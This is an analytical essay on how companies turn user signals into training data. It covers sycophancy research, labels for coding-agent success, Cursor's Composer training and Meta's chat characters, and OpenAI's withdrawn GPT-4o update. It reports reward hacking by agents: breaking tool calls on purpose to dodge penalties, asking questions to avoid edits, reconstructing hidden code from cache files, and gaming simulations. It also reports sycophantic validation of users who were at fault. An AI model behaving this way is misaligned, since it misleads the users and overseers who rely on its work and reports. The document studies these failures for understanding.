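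They tested the results on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training. It didn't change when training included no validation-seekers.

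There are two possible explanations for such a rise. The model might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or it might have become readier to reassure everybody. To separate them, the researchers used two standard measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters whom it clears, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it clears people more readily. Training lowered c and left d′ the same or slightly higher, so the model distinguished the two groups about as well as before but cleared people in both more readily.

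The model cleared more at-fault posters even when they asked to be told honestly if they were wrong. The share it cleared rose by 11 points with that request and 13 points without it. Other users' preferences thus led to worse answers for people who wanted honesty.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, they reproduced the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. The model then judged at least 96% of posters who wanted validation to be not at fault, whether or not they were, and cleared fewer of the others. The problem a company gets may therefore depend on how much information the model has about each user. A product that stores past conversations could be more prone to targeting, and an anonymous one to leniency toward everyone.

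In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the success label the same and changed only the mix of users. A company could presumably change what its model learns in the same way, by attracting different customers, without editing the selection rule.

Standard sycophancy tests also missed most of this effect. The researchers then examined six publicly available models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than the models they were built from to clear at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The empathy-trained models also differ from their originals in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The controlled experiments used simulated users and small models, and tested only one kind of judgement. The best-known case with real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew for being sycophantic.

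### Finished, accepted and uncontested code

A company can define success for a coding agent in ways it can't for a chat about someone's family, such as whether the tests pass or whether the developer keeps the code. These labels often conflict. Take the agent that fixed a date function, broke the export page and then repaired its work. Suppose the tests didn't cover the export page, the second edit replaced the first, and the developer later merged the result into the main code.

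| Success label | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | Good | Good |
| The user didn't complain | Bad | Good |
| The developer merged the work | Good | Good |
| The code survived in the merged version | Bad | Good |

Two of the four labels would present the broken edit to the next model as a good example.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, compared the last two labels on about 38,000 conversations with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They split each conversation into segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares itself finished. If the developer merged the work, every segment that contributed to it counted as a success. Survival is more precise:

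survival = the segment's lines still present in the merged version ÷ all the lines it added or changed

The researchers could calculate survival for only 4% of segments and determine a merge outcome for only 6%. Segments that they couldn't link to a saved code change had no survival score. A company that trained only on surviving code would therefore usually exclude sessions in which the agent explained something, planned the work or asked a question, however useful those sessions were.

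They also fine-tuned the same Qwen coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments, each chosen differently, and tried each version on SWE-bench Verified, where the original model solved 46.6% of the 500 problems. Training on random segments gave 46.2%, on segments chosen by a model that predicted success 47.8%, and on segments whose code had survived completely 50.4%. The best version solved only 19 more problems than the original, too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. SWE-bench also measures only whether the agent fixes the bug, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of these selection rules made the agent more or less honest about work it hadn't tested.

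Survival is also an imperfect label, because code can survive either because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reviews studies of how long agents' code lasts after developers merge it, and finds that their results conflict. The studies' methods differ in such things as how long they follow the code, so a reader can't tell whether the results conflict because of the agents or because of the methods.

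"No complaint" is an even less reliable label. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions with real users, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who knows what they want and corrects the agent in detail. Yet when a language model rated how successful each session was, 87.5% scored 50 or more, so many of these users evidently got what they wanted while complaining along the way. Keeping only sessions without complaints would discard much of the work done with demanding, knowledgeable users and favour people who don't check. A low rating may also be a poor guide to the quality of the agent's work, since users interrupted many of the lowest-rated sessions before it could produce anything.

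Counting only finished tasks creates a different problem. *SWE-Together* (2026) points out that two agents can leave a project in a similar state after needing very different amounts of correction, so its benchmark scores the correctness of the final code separately from how often a simulated user had to step in. If sessions were labeled only by the final code, one that took a single request and one that took ten angry requests would count as equally good examples.

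### The case for learning from users

Paid annotators aren't a safe default either. They usually follow guidelines that the company wrote, and the answers they judge don't affect them. Han and colleagues argue that conventional training therefore optimises what researchers think users want, which may differ from what millions of people with varied needs and values want. Automatic tests have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues trained models on benchmark results alone and had them predict which real coding sessions had succeeded. The models did no better than guessing. Models trained on real sessions did better, but even the best of them would rank a successful segment above an unsuccessful one only about 69% of the time.

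User signals are most convincing when the user is able to judge the result and responsible for it. Tencent's code-completion system follows this reasoning and learns from the code that developers leave in place. Dong and colleagues argue that professionals who must answer for the finished program will correct flawed suggestions, and that the corrections contain knowledge the model lacked. Their model also worked well for developers outside the company and kept improving with more data. The argument is weaker for users who are seeking comfort or can't see a tool's error message.

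Williams and colleagues acknowledge that paid annotators have one safety advantage. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

#### Building a reward model from real conversations

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that ordinary conversations can produce a useful reward model. The researchers started with WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The Qwen Team found similar reactions in coding sessions.

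The researchers used a language model to sort the follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question counted as mildly positive. They dropped messages that remained unclear and trained a reward model on the other 186,000 to predict the level. The results were mixed but respectable on standard tests of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The larger version scored 86% on RewardBench, where the best conventional model reached 95%. But it beat every conventional model in the comparison on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which checks whether style or length skews a reward model's scores. Using it to train a Llama model raised that model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, while using a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4%.

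For the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model. This supports the claim that a broad public can offer something a small group of annotators can't.

Refusals again caused trouble because users had often reacted angrily when a chatbot correctly declined a request. The researchers used a language model to find and fix the labels based on these reactions, changing only 572, or about 0.3% of the data. This correction raised the share of test cases in which the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%.

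Peng and colleagues present this as a clear success, but the correction also reduced the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests from 97% to 72%. On these requests, the model should score a helpful answer above a refusal. A few hundred labels determined whether the reward model would lean towards answering dangerous requests or towards refusing innocent ones. Whoever decides how to label refusals is making a safety decision, even if it looks like routine data cleaning.

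#### Correcting for silence

Most satisfied users do nothing, which creates a different bias. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely a friendly chat message, however much they liked it. If doing nothing counts as failure, the model learns to produce things people copy.

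The researchers treat a copy as the result of two events: the user liked the answer, and the user was disposed to act. Let y be the chance that a user likes an answer and t the chance that they are disposed to copy what they like. The chance of a copy is then y · t. If there is no copy, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

y · (1 − t) ÷ (1 − y · t)

Suppose that users like 80% of both factual answers and chat messages, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat messages they like. The copy rates would be 40% and 4%, even though users like both kinds of answer equally often. Under the formula, the chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is 67% for factual answers and 79% for chat messages. The method trains a reward model on these chances instead of treating every uncopied answer as a failure. It updates its estimates of y and t throughout training.

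On three datasets, this correction recovered people's real preferences much better than counting silence as failure. On one of them, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in preferences, up from 15%. Assistants trained with the corrected reward model also did better on safety tests. But the researchers simulated the copying by hiding ratings in datasets that already had them, and they assumed that a copy always means approval.

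A real log would be harder to correct. A copy rate of 40% could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and half of those copied it, or that half liked it and 80% of those copied it. The log would look the same either way, so a company would probably have to ask a sample of users whether they liked the answer.

Even a perfect correction would recover only what users liked at the time. The traveller with the failed booking was satisfied, so data from more users or a better interpretation of silence would not reveal the problem, but the booking tool's error message would. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents on tool outputs as well as on users' replies and corrections, so a company can use both kinds of evidence if whoever defines the success label decides to count them.

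## Discards, thresholds, caps and weights

The success label is one of many settings in a training pipeline. Engineers also decide which records to throw out as broken, what score an example must reach, how many examples may come from one source and how much each example counts. Cursor and Meta have both described settings like these that changed what training rewarded, although the work looks like data cleaning and engineers often have sound technical reasons for their choices.

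After publishing most of its account, Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build at the end of November. Cursor's usage data now also goes into training a model meant for more than programming. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company and SpaceXAI trained that model partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Cursor gave no criteria for choosing that data.

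### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's own coding agent runs on a family of models called Composer. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, and training on live users comes afterwards. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explained this order in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, saying that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from.

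The live cycle starts in the editor, which records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the reward. Cursor then tests the new version on its evaluation suites for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

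Cursor has a technical reason to work this fast. The derivation that treats selecting data as a form of reward becomes less reliable as a model grows more different from the one that produced its data, and reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues want nearly all the sessions to come from the version they are training, because older sessions would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

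The evaluation suites include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, but the median task changes 181 lines of code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes tests of how the agent handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions it should answer without editing any code. Jackson and colleagues name only CursorBench as part of the five-hour cycle, so the other tests may not run every time.

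Cursor also ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error.

These measures may also be close to what the training rewarded. Jackson and colleagues confirm that part of the reward depends on edits, and Cassano said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. He declined to describe the reward signal used to train Composer 2 when the interviewer asked about it. If the live reward included lasting edits and satisfied follow-ups, the A/B test shows that training achieved its target but is weak evidence that the target was right.

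### Ways out of a hard task

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded examples that contained invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that success earns a reward of a, failure costs b, and a discarded session counts as 0. If the agent's chance of success is p, its expected reward for trying is

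p · a − (1 − p) · b

This is greater than 0 only when p is greater than b ÷ (a + b). If a and b are both 1, the agent should try when its chance of success is above 50% and break the call when it is below 50%. Trying has an expected reward of −0.4 on a task with a 30% chance of success and 0.6 on a task with an 80% chance.

Many training methods subtract the average reward before updating the model. A discarded session then has the same effect as an average one, so the agent does better by breaking the call on any task where its expected reward is below average.

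Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, but it hasn't published the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a broken call is c, the agent still does better to break the call whenever p is less than (b − c) ÷ (a + b). With a and b at 1 and c at 0.5, the agent would still do better to break the call on tasks where its chance of success was below 25%. The incentive disappears only if the penalty for a broken call is at least as large as the penalty for a failed attempt.

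Penalties of this kind get weaker as sessions get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore added a correction at the turn where the mistake occurred. During training, it inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards those changed probabilities for that turn, without the hint.

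#### Questions instead of edits

Composer also exploited the part of its reward that came from edits. It wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, however rarely the agent edited. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but it hasn't explained the quirk or the change.

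In the invented example, a rule that kept satisfied users' sessions made clarifying questions almost disappear, while Cursor's rule made them more common. In both cases, the agent's behavior would have changed without anyone deciding that it should. How often an agent stops to check what the user wants is an important part of its character, particularly when it can delete files or change a live system.

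#### The same arithmetic used on purpose

Giving zero reward for doing nothing can be useful when doing nothing is often the right choice. Cursor Tab, the company's completion tool, predicts a developer's next edit and either shows it or shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these numbers, the formula gives a threshold of 0.25 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%, so the model should make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance that the developer will accept it.

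The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. The model trained with it made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted those it made 28% more often. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

Cursor chose how confident Tab should be before it interrupts a user. The discard rule gave Composer a similar threshold that nobody chose, and a broken tool call is never what the user wants.

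Overlong sessions raise the same issue. Some researchers leave a session out of the update if it exceeds the maximum length, which seems fair because the agent never finished. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites mixed results from this practice, including one project in which outputs lengthened too quickly, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the limit. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept overlong sessions in the update.

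### Weights that magnify small differences

Cursor also left out a common rescaling step. In simulated training, the agent attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task. Some methods then divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread, so that every task has a similar influence.

Suppose that half the attempts at a task are right and score 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives rescaled scores of +1 and −1. On another task, every attempt is right, but half lose 0.02 for a slightly untidy comment. The average is now 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the rescaled scores are again +1 and −1. The model gets as strong a push towards tidy comments as towards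 correct code. Cursor avoids dividing by the standard deviation for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

This matters more when the reward has many small parts. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for behavior such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It sometimes adds more during training, as when Composer began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or when it started using the terminal for everything instead of its other tools.

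Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the agent used, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = ½, for example, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. This makes the agent quick on easy requests while letting it work for a long time on hard ones. As a result, it learned some efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

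The penalty also discourages double-checking more on easy tasks than on hard ones. If an agent fixes a small date function and then tests the export page, the extra test falls on the steep part of the curve and adds a relatively large penalty. Running the test benefits the agent only if a broken export page would probably lower the rest of its reward. Cursor reports no decline in testing, so this is only a possible problem to check for.

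### Whether real users catch the mistakes

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data, converts it into signals or calculates the reward. But they argue that such hacks are harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will notice if it isn't, they say, so each attempted hack works like a bug report.

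Cassano described models that could sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tried tricks in the simulation to get a better reward. Training on live use avoids that problem. Simulated training has also produced hacks that no customer would have seen. Composer 2.5 once worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools.

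But the two live cases don't support the argument very well. A developer may well have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but the pipeline discarded the example, so the annoyance couldn't affect the reward. Cursor hasn't explained how it discovered that trick. It credits monitoring with revealing the problem with clarifying questions, and its published chart tracks the share of responses that contained edits. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it, their reaction reaches the data, and someone is monitoring a measure that would show it.

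Jackson and colleagues also make their claim conditional. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but it may not. For example, an agent that falsely reports a successful test might please the user within the hour or so that Cursor currently waits for feedback. The company expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but more informative, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with failures that show up late.

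### Meta's three phases of curation

Meta retrains its chat characters much less often. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The last eight came after the public launch in July 2024, about three to six weeks apart.

Meta first applies its privacy and safety filters, then removes near-duplicate prompts. In the third phase, it adjusts the sample to match either the original traffic or preset targets.

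If one character accounted for 12% of all conversations, Meta's 3% cap per character would cut its influence to a quarter. Meta also monitors language, region, the user's purpose, and the difficulty and quality of prompts. It balances short and long conversations partly for a business reason, which is to keep its heaviest users.

These settings select prompts rather than responses, so they mainly determine which kinds of request the model trains on. The choice of prompts can still have a large effect. In an A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's traffic, rather than from earlier versions', raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Switching to a better reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by a similar 1.5%.

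Prompts can also teach a style that the reward doesn't measure. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so using them couldn't raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the prompts, and they began cleaning the prompts as well as correcting the reward.

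#### Looking for hard prompts and finding romance

Training is most useful on prompts that the current model handles badly. A common way to find them is to have the model write several responses to each prompt, score the responses, and select the prompts with the lowest average scores. When Nie and colleagues tried this, roleplay and romantic prompts were over-represented fourfold in the selection.

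The reward model was trained to compare responses to the same prompt, and nothing in its training made scores comparable between prompts. It gave systematically lower scores to long conversations, and roleplay and romance conversations tend to be long. Using low scores to find difficult conversations therefore selected long ones instead, which would have trained the chatbot on flirting far more than its users' requests justified.

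The team switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. If four responses all score 2, the low average may just reflect the length of the conversation, and the scores give no basis for preferring one response over another in training. If they score 1, 3, 5 and 7, the model can sometimes answer well and can learn from its better responses. This method still relies on the reward model, so it could also favour prompts on which the scores are erratic.

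#### The score threshold

Meta's rejection sampling keeps a response only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. It may have a related weakness, which Nie and colleagues don't discuss. If long conversations get systematically low scores, fewer of their responses will pass. The bias that gave the chatbot too much romance when Meta looked for low scores would then leave it with too little.

Suppose the system writes ten responses to each prompt. If each response to a short conversation has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If each response to a long conversation has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The short conversation would be more than twice as likely to supply a training example, even if the responses were equally good. Meta could correct for this by adjusting the final mix or by setting a separate threshold for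 each kind of conversation.

### How Meta measured progress

Nie and colleagues aim to increase both the breadth of engagement (regular use) and its depth (amount of use). Depth leaves out anyone who didn't use the product, so it can rise when people leave. Suppose five users send 2 messages each and five send 20, for an average of 11. If the five light users leave, the average rises to 20 even though the total falls. Breadth would fall too, so it makes sense to use both measures. Neither distinguishes a user who enjoys the characters from one who has come to depend on them.

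The project succeeded by these measures. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% over the previous model, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8%. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both measures, but their detailed results support only six. Version 8's breadth fell by less than the margin of error, and version 12's depth fell by 2.9%.

Version 12 had looked unusually promising beforehand. To compare versions, Meta measures how often its reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's, where 50% means no difference. On prompts from user traffic, version 12 scored higher 70.7% of the time. But among real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of response that the reward model couldn't score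 reliably.

The reward model had given version 12 a win rate of only 43.7% against its predecessor on prompts from internal testers, which was a warning. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble. It also set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal.

There is better evidence for the gap than for the ceiling. Nie and colleagues report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but their results give version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 exceeded 65% too and did very well. The two versions' win rates on internal prompts were 57.3% and 63.7%, so their gaps were far smaller than version 12's 27 points. A strict 65% ceiling would have blocked these two versions, which were among Meta's best, as well as its worst.

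### Four biases in user signals

Meta had also considered rewarding the chatbot directly for user signals such as a thumbs-up. In a small study, its predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation mostly agreed with the reward model built from annotators' preferences. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made user signals unsuitable as a direct reward:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users tend to ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The signal therefore favours wordy answers over questions.
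- **Endings.** Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal favours flattery, much as hearts favoured goodbyes in Meta's general chatbot.
- **Different habits for different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between, say, romantic roleplay and image generation. A model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the response at all.
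- **Earlier turns.** A user who was already happy is likely to react well to the next message too. The signal model gives too much weight to the mood of the conversation and too little to the latest response.

Because of these findings and the failure of version 12, Meta uses the signals only to help rank responses in rejection sampling. Ranking is still selection, so by the lower-bound argument it still rewards whatever the signals favour, though less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Picking the best of ten responses can make a kind of reply at most ten times as common in one round, although a score threshold can increase it further. Reinforcement learning can keep making a reply more common for as long as it earns more reward. The tenfold limit applies to each round separately, so a small bias could still accumulate from version to version.

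Meta checks for some of this by comparing how often certain features appear in the responses that rejection sampling accepts and in those it rejects. A similar comparison of keep rates would have exposed the overstating agent. The features Nie and colleagues list are stylistic, such as length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases. Meta could use the same method to count flattery or attempts to keep a user from leaving.

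The annotators don't provide a fully independent standard either, because Meta asks them to rank responses by how engaging they are. Meta treats their preferences as its main reward and considers them cleaner than user signals.

### Meta's safety checks

Meta applies the safety standards of Llama 3.1, the model it started from, to reduce both unsafe replies and needless refusals. Automatic classifiers check characters when someone creates or changes them, and block unsafe prompts and replies during live conversations. The system rejects any new character that fails a required rule. People review uncertain cases and characters that users have reported. Each new version of the model must also pass automated evaluation and red-teaming.

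Classifiers that screen training traffic protect annotators and keep the model from imitating harmful replies. Like Cursor's discard rule, however, they remove bad examples without penalising them. Meta compensates by adding separate safety examples and safety preference data. How well that works depends on whether those examples cover the problems that arise in real conversations.

Nie and colleagues report needless refusals for each version but give no comparable figures for unsafe replies, so outsiders can't tell whether safety improved or worsened as engagement grew. The checks they describe apply to characters, messages and finished models. A sampling rule that quadruples romantic prompts could pass every check, since each prompt might be acceptable by itself.

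The table sets out the main settings from both companies, including some that worked as intended.

| Setting | What it looks like | What it rewards or favours | How the company noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding invalid tool calls (Cursor) | Removing corrupt data | Breaking a call when failure is likely | Not published |
| Basing part of the reward on edits (Cursor) | Measuring useful work | Asking questions to avoid risky edits | Monitoring of the editing rate |
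| A 25% threshold for suggestions (Cursor Tab) | Hiding weak suggestions | Silence when acceptance is unlikely | No problem reported; the effect was intended |
| Dividing rewards by their spread (rejected by Cursor) | Standard rescaling | Trivial differences between correct answers | Analysis of the training method |
| A 3% cap per character and a 10% minimum for openings (Meta) | Balancing the sample | A wider range of characters and better first replies | No problem reported |
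| Choosing prompts with the lowest average score (Meta) | Finding hard cases | Practice at roleplay and romance | A fourfold excess of those prompts |
| Rewarding thumbs-up directly (rejected by Meta) | Listening to users | Wordy answers and flattering goodbyes | A study of the signals |
| Training version 12 hard against the reward model (Meta) | Making full use of the reward | Replies that the reward model overrates | Diverging win rates and a fall in engagement depth |

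## Which teams make the choice

People who train models supplied most of the published detail about Meta's and Cursor's settings. That counts against the claim that product and growth teams decide what a model learns from its users, at least in its simplest form. But the choice involves four separate decisions, and a company may give each of them to a different group:

- what counts as success, meaning the metric the company wants to improve
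- which sessions or user signals enter training, and in what form
- how much weight they get relative to everything else
- whether to release the resulting model

A researcher may write every line of a selection rule while working towards a metric that a product manager chose.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published a detailed explanation of the update on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation is a better source on the people involved than OpenAI's explanation, which covers the training better.

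### How OpenAI came to release the update

OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines the promising ones in a single model. The April update included fresher data, changes to memory, better use of feedback, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

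An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the model can either give an honest answer or flatter the user. The primary reward gives honesty 0.8 and flattery 0.6, while a reward based on user ratings gives honesty 0.3 and flattery 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − w, honesty earns more as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

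This holds when w is below 0.25. A team that tests the ratings reward at a weight of 0.15 will find that honesty still wins. A second team that tests another reward with the same bias, also at 0.15, will find the same. When the company combines the two, their total weight is 0.3, and flattery wins by 0.69 to 0.65. Neither team's test could have revealed this, so someone has to be responsible for the total. (Memory and fresher data aren't rewards, so the real interaction at OpenAI was probably messier.)

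OpenAI's engineers produced many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some users. The winner was a version staff came to call HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

By then, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had come to see return rates as an important measure. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 after product jobs at Dropbox and Instacart. Early in 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage mattered.

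Before the launch, HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", a hands-on trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against HH's good test results. It launched HH because the users who had tried it responded well, and has since called this the wrong decision.

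The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

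Staff from several teams met that Monday to work out what had gone wrong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the staff found that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, similarly says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

But the new reward can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version called GG, released in late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

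If GG was already sycophantic, the reward that OpenAI added in April made an existing tendency worse. That tendency could have come from at least two sources. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some way other than the April reward. Earlier A/B tests may also have favoured agreeable versions.

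### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing because some of its expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but it acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

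Both accounts could be accurate. Testers may have discussed sycophancy on Slack but mentioned only tone in their formal feedback, and some people may have described over-the-top validation as a problem with style. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If nobody had identified the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had identified it and OpenAI launched anyway, a better test might not have been enough, because the team could not delay a launch.

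A company may prefer to say it missed a problem rather than that it overrode a warning, and employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Three people described the same Slack channel, so it probably existed, but whoever approved the launch may not have read it. In both the company's and the employees' accounts, Model Behavior could advise on the release but couldn't prevent it.

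Some staff had worried about this sort of harm since before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was among those who thought this use was risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

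The Replika dispute was about which customers to serve, so policy staff could easily understand the stakes and join the discussion. The weight of one reward among many is far less visible. Neither account of the GPT-4o update mentions anyone outside the product and training teams reviewing that weight before launch.

### How a product metric reaches training

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about how companies train language models, attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy in the GPT-4o episode to a simple error in training and evaluation (*Sycophancy and the art of the model*, 2025). Lambert disagrees with people who concluded that OpenAI had made it sycophantic on purpose to keep users coming back. Lambert had talked to leading staff who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and reports that there was pressure to increase retention, but that it "isn't remotely on their radar". They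 were more concerned with problems such as getting models to answer the right sensitive questions.

Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' ratings, and that the chatbot could exploit it too easily. He thinks a model trained on several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the neglected question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answer. Schulman thinks that having the same person do both probably leads to sycophancy. On this reading, the decisive choices were technical decisions that researchers would normally make, such as whose ratings to learn from and how to combine them with other rewards.

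This is useful evidence against the idea that a growth team dictated the training, but it is limited. Lambert doesn't name the sources or their companies, and the sources train behaviour rather than define product metrics or approve releases. Their account is also compatible with the Times's reporting. A company can train towards retention even if none of its trainers are thinking about it, because it may choose between whole models using an A/B test that partly measures how often users return.

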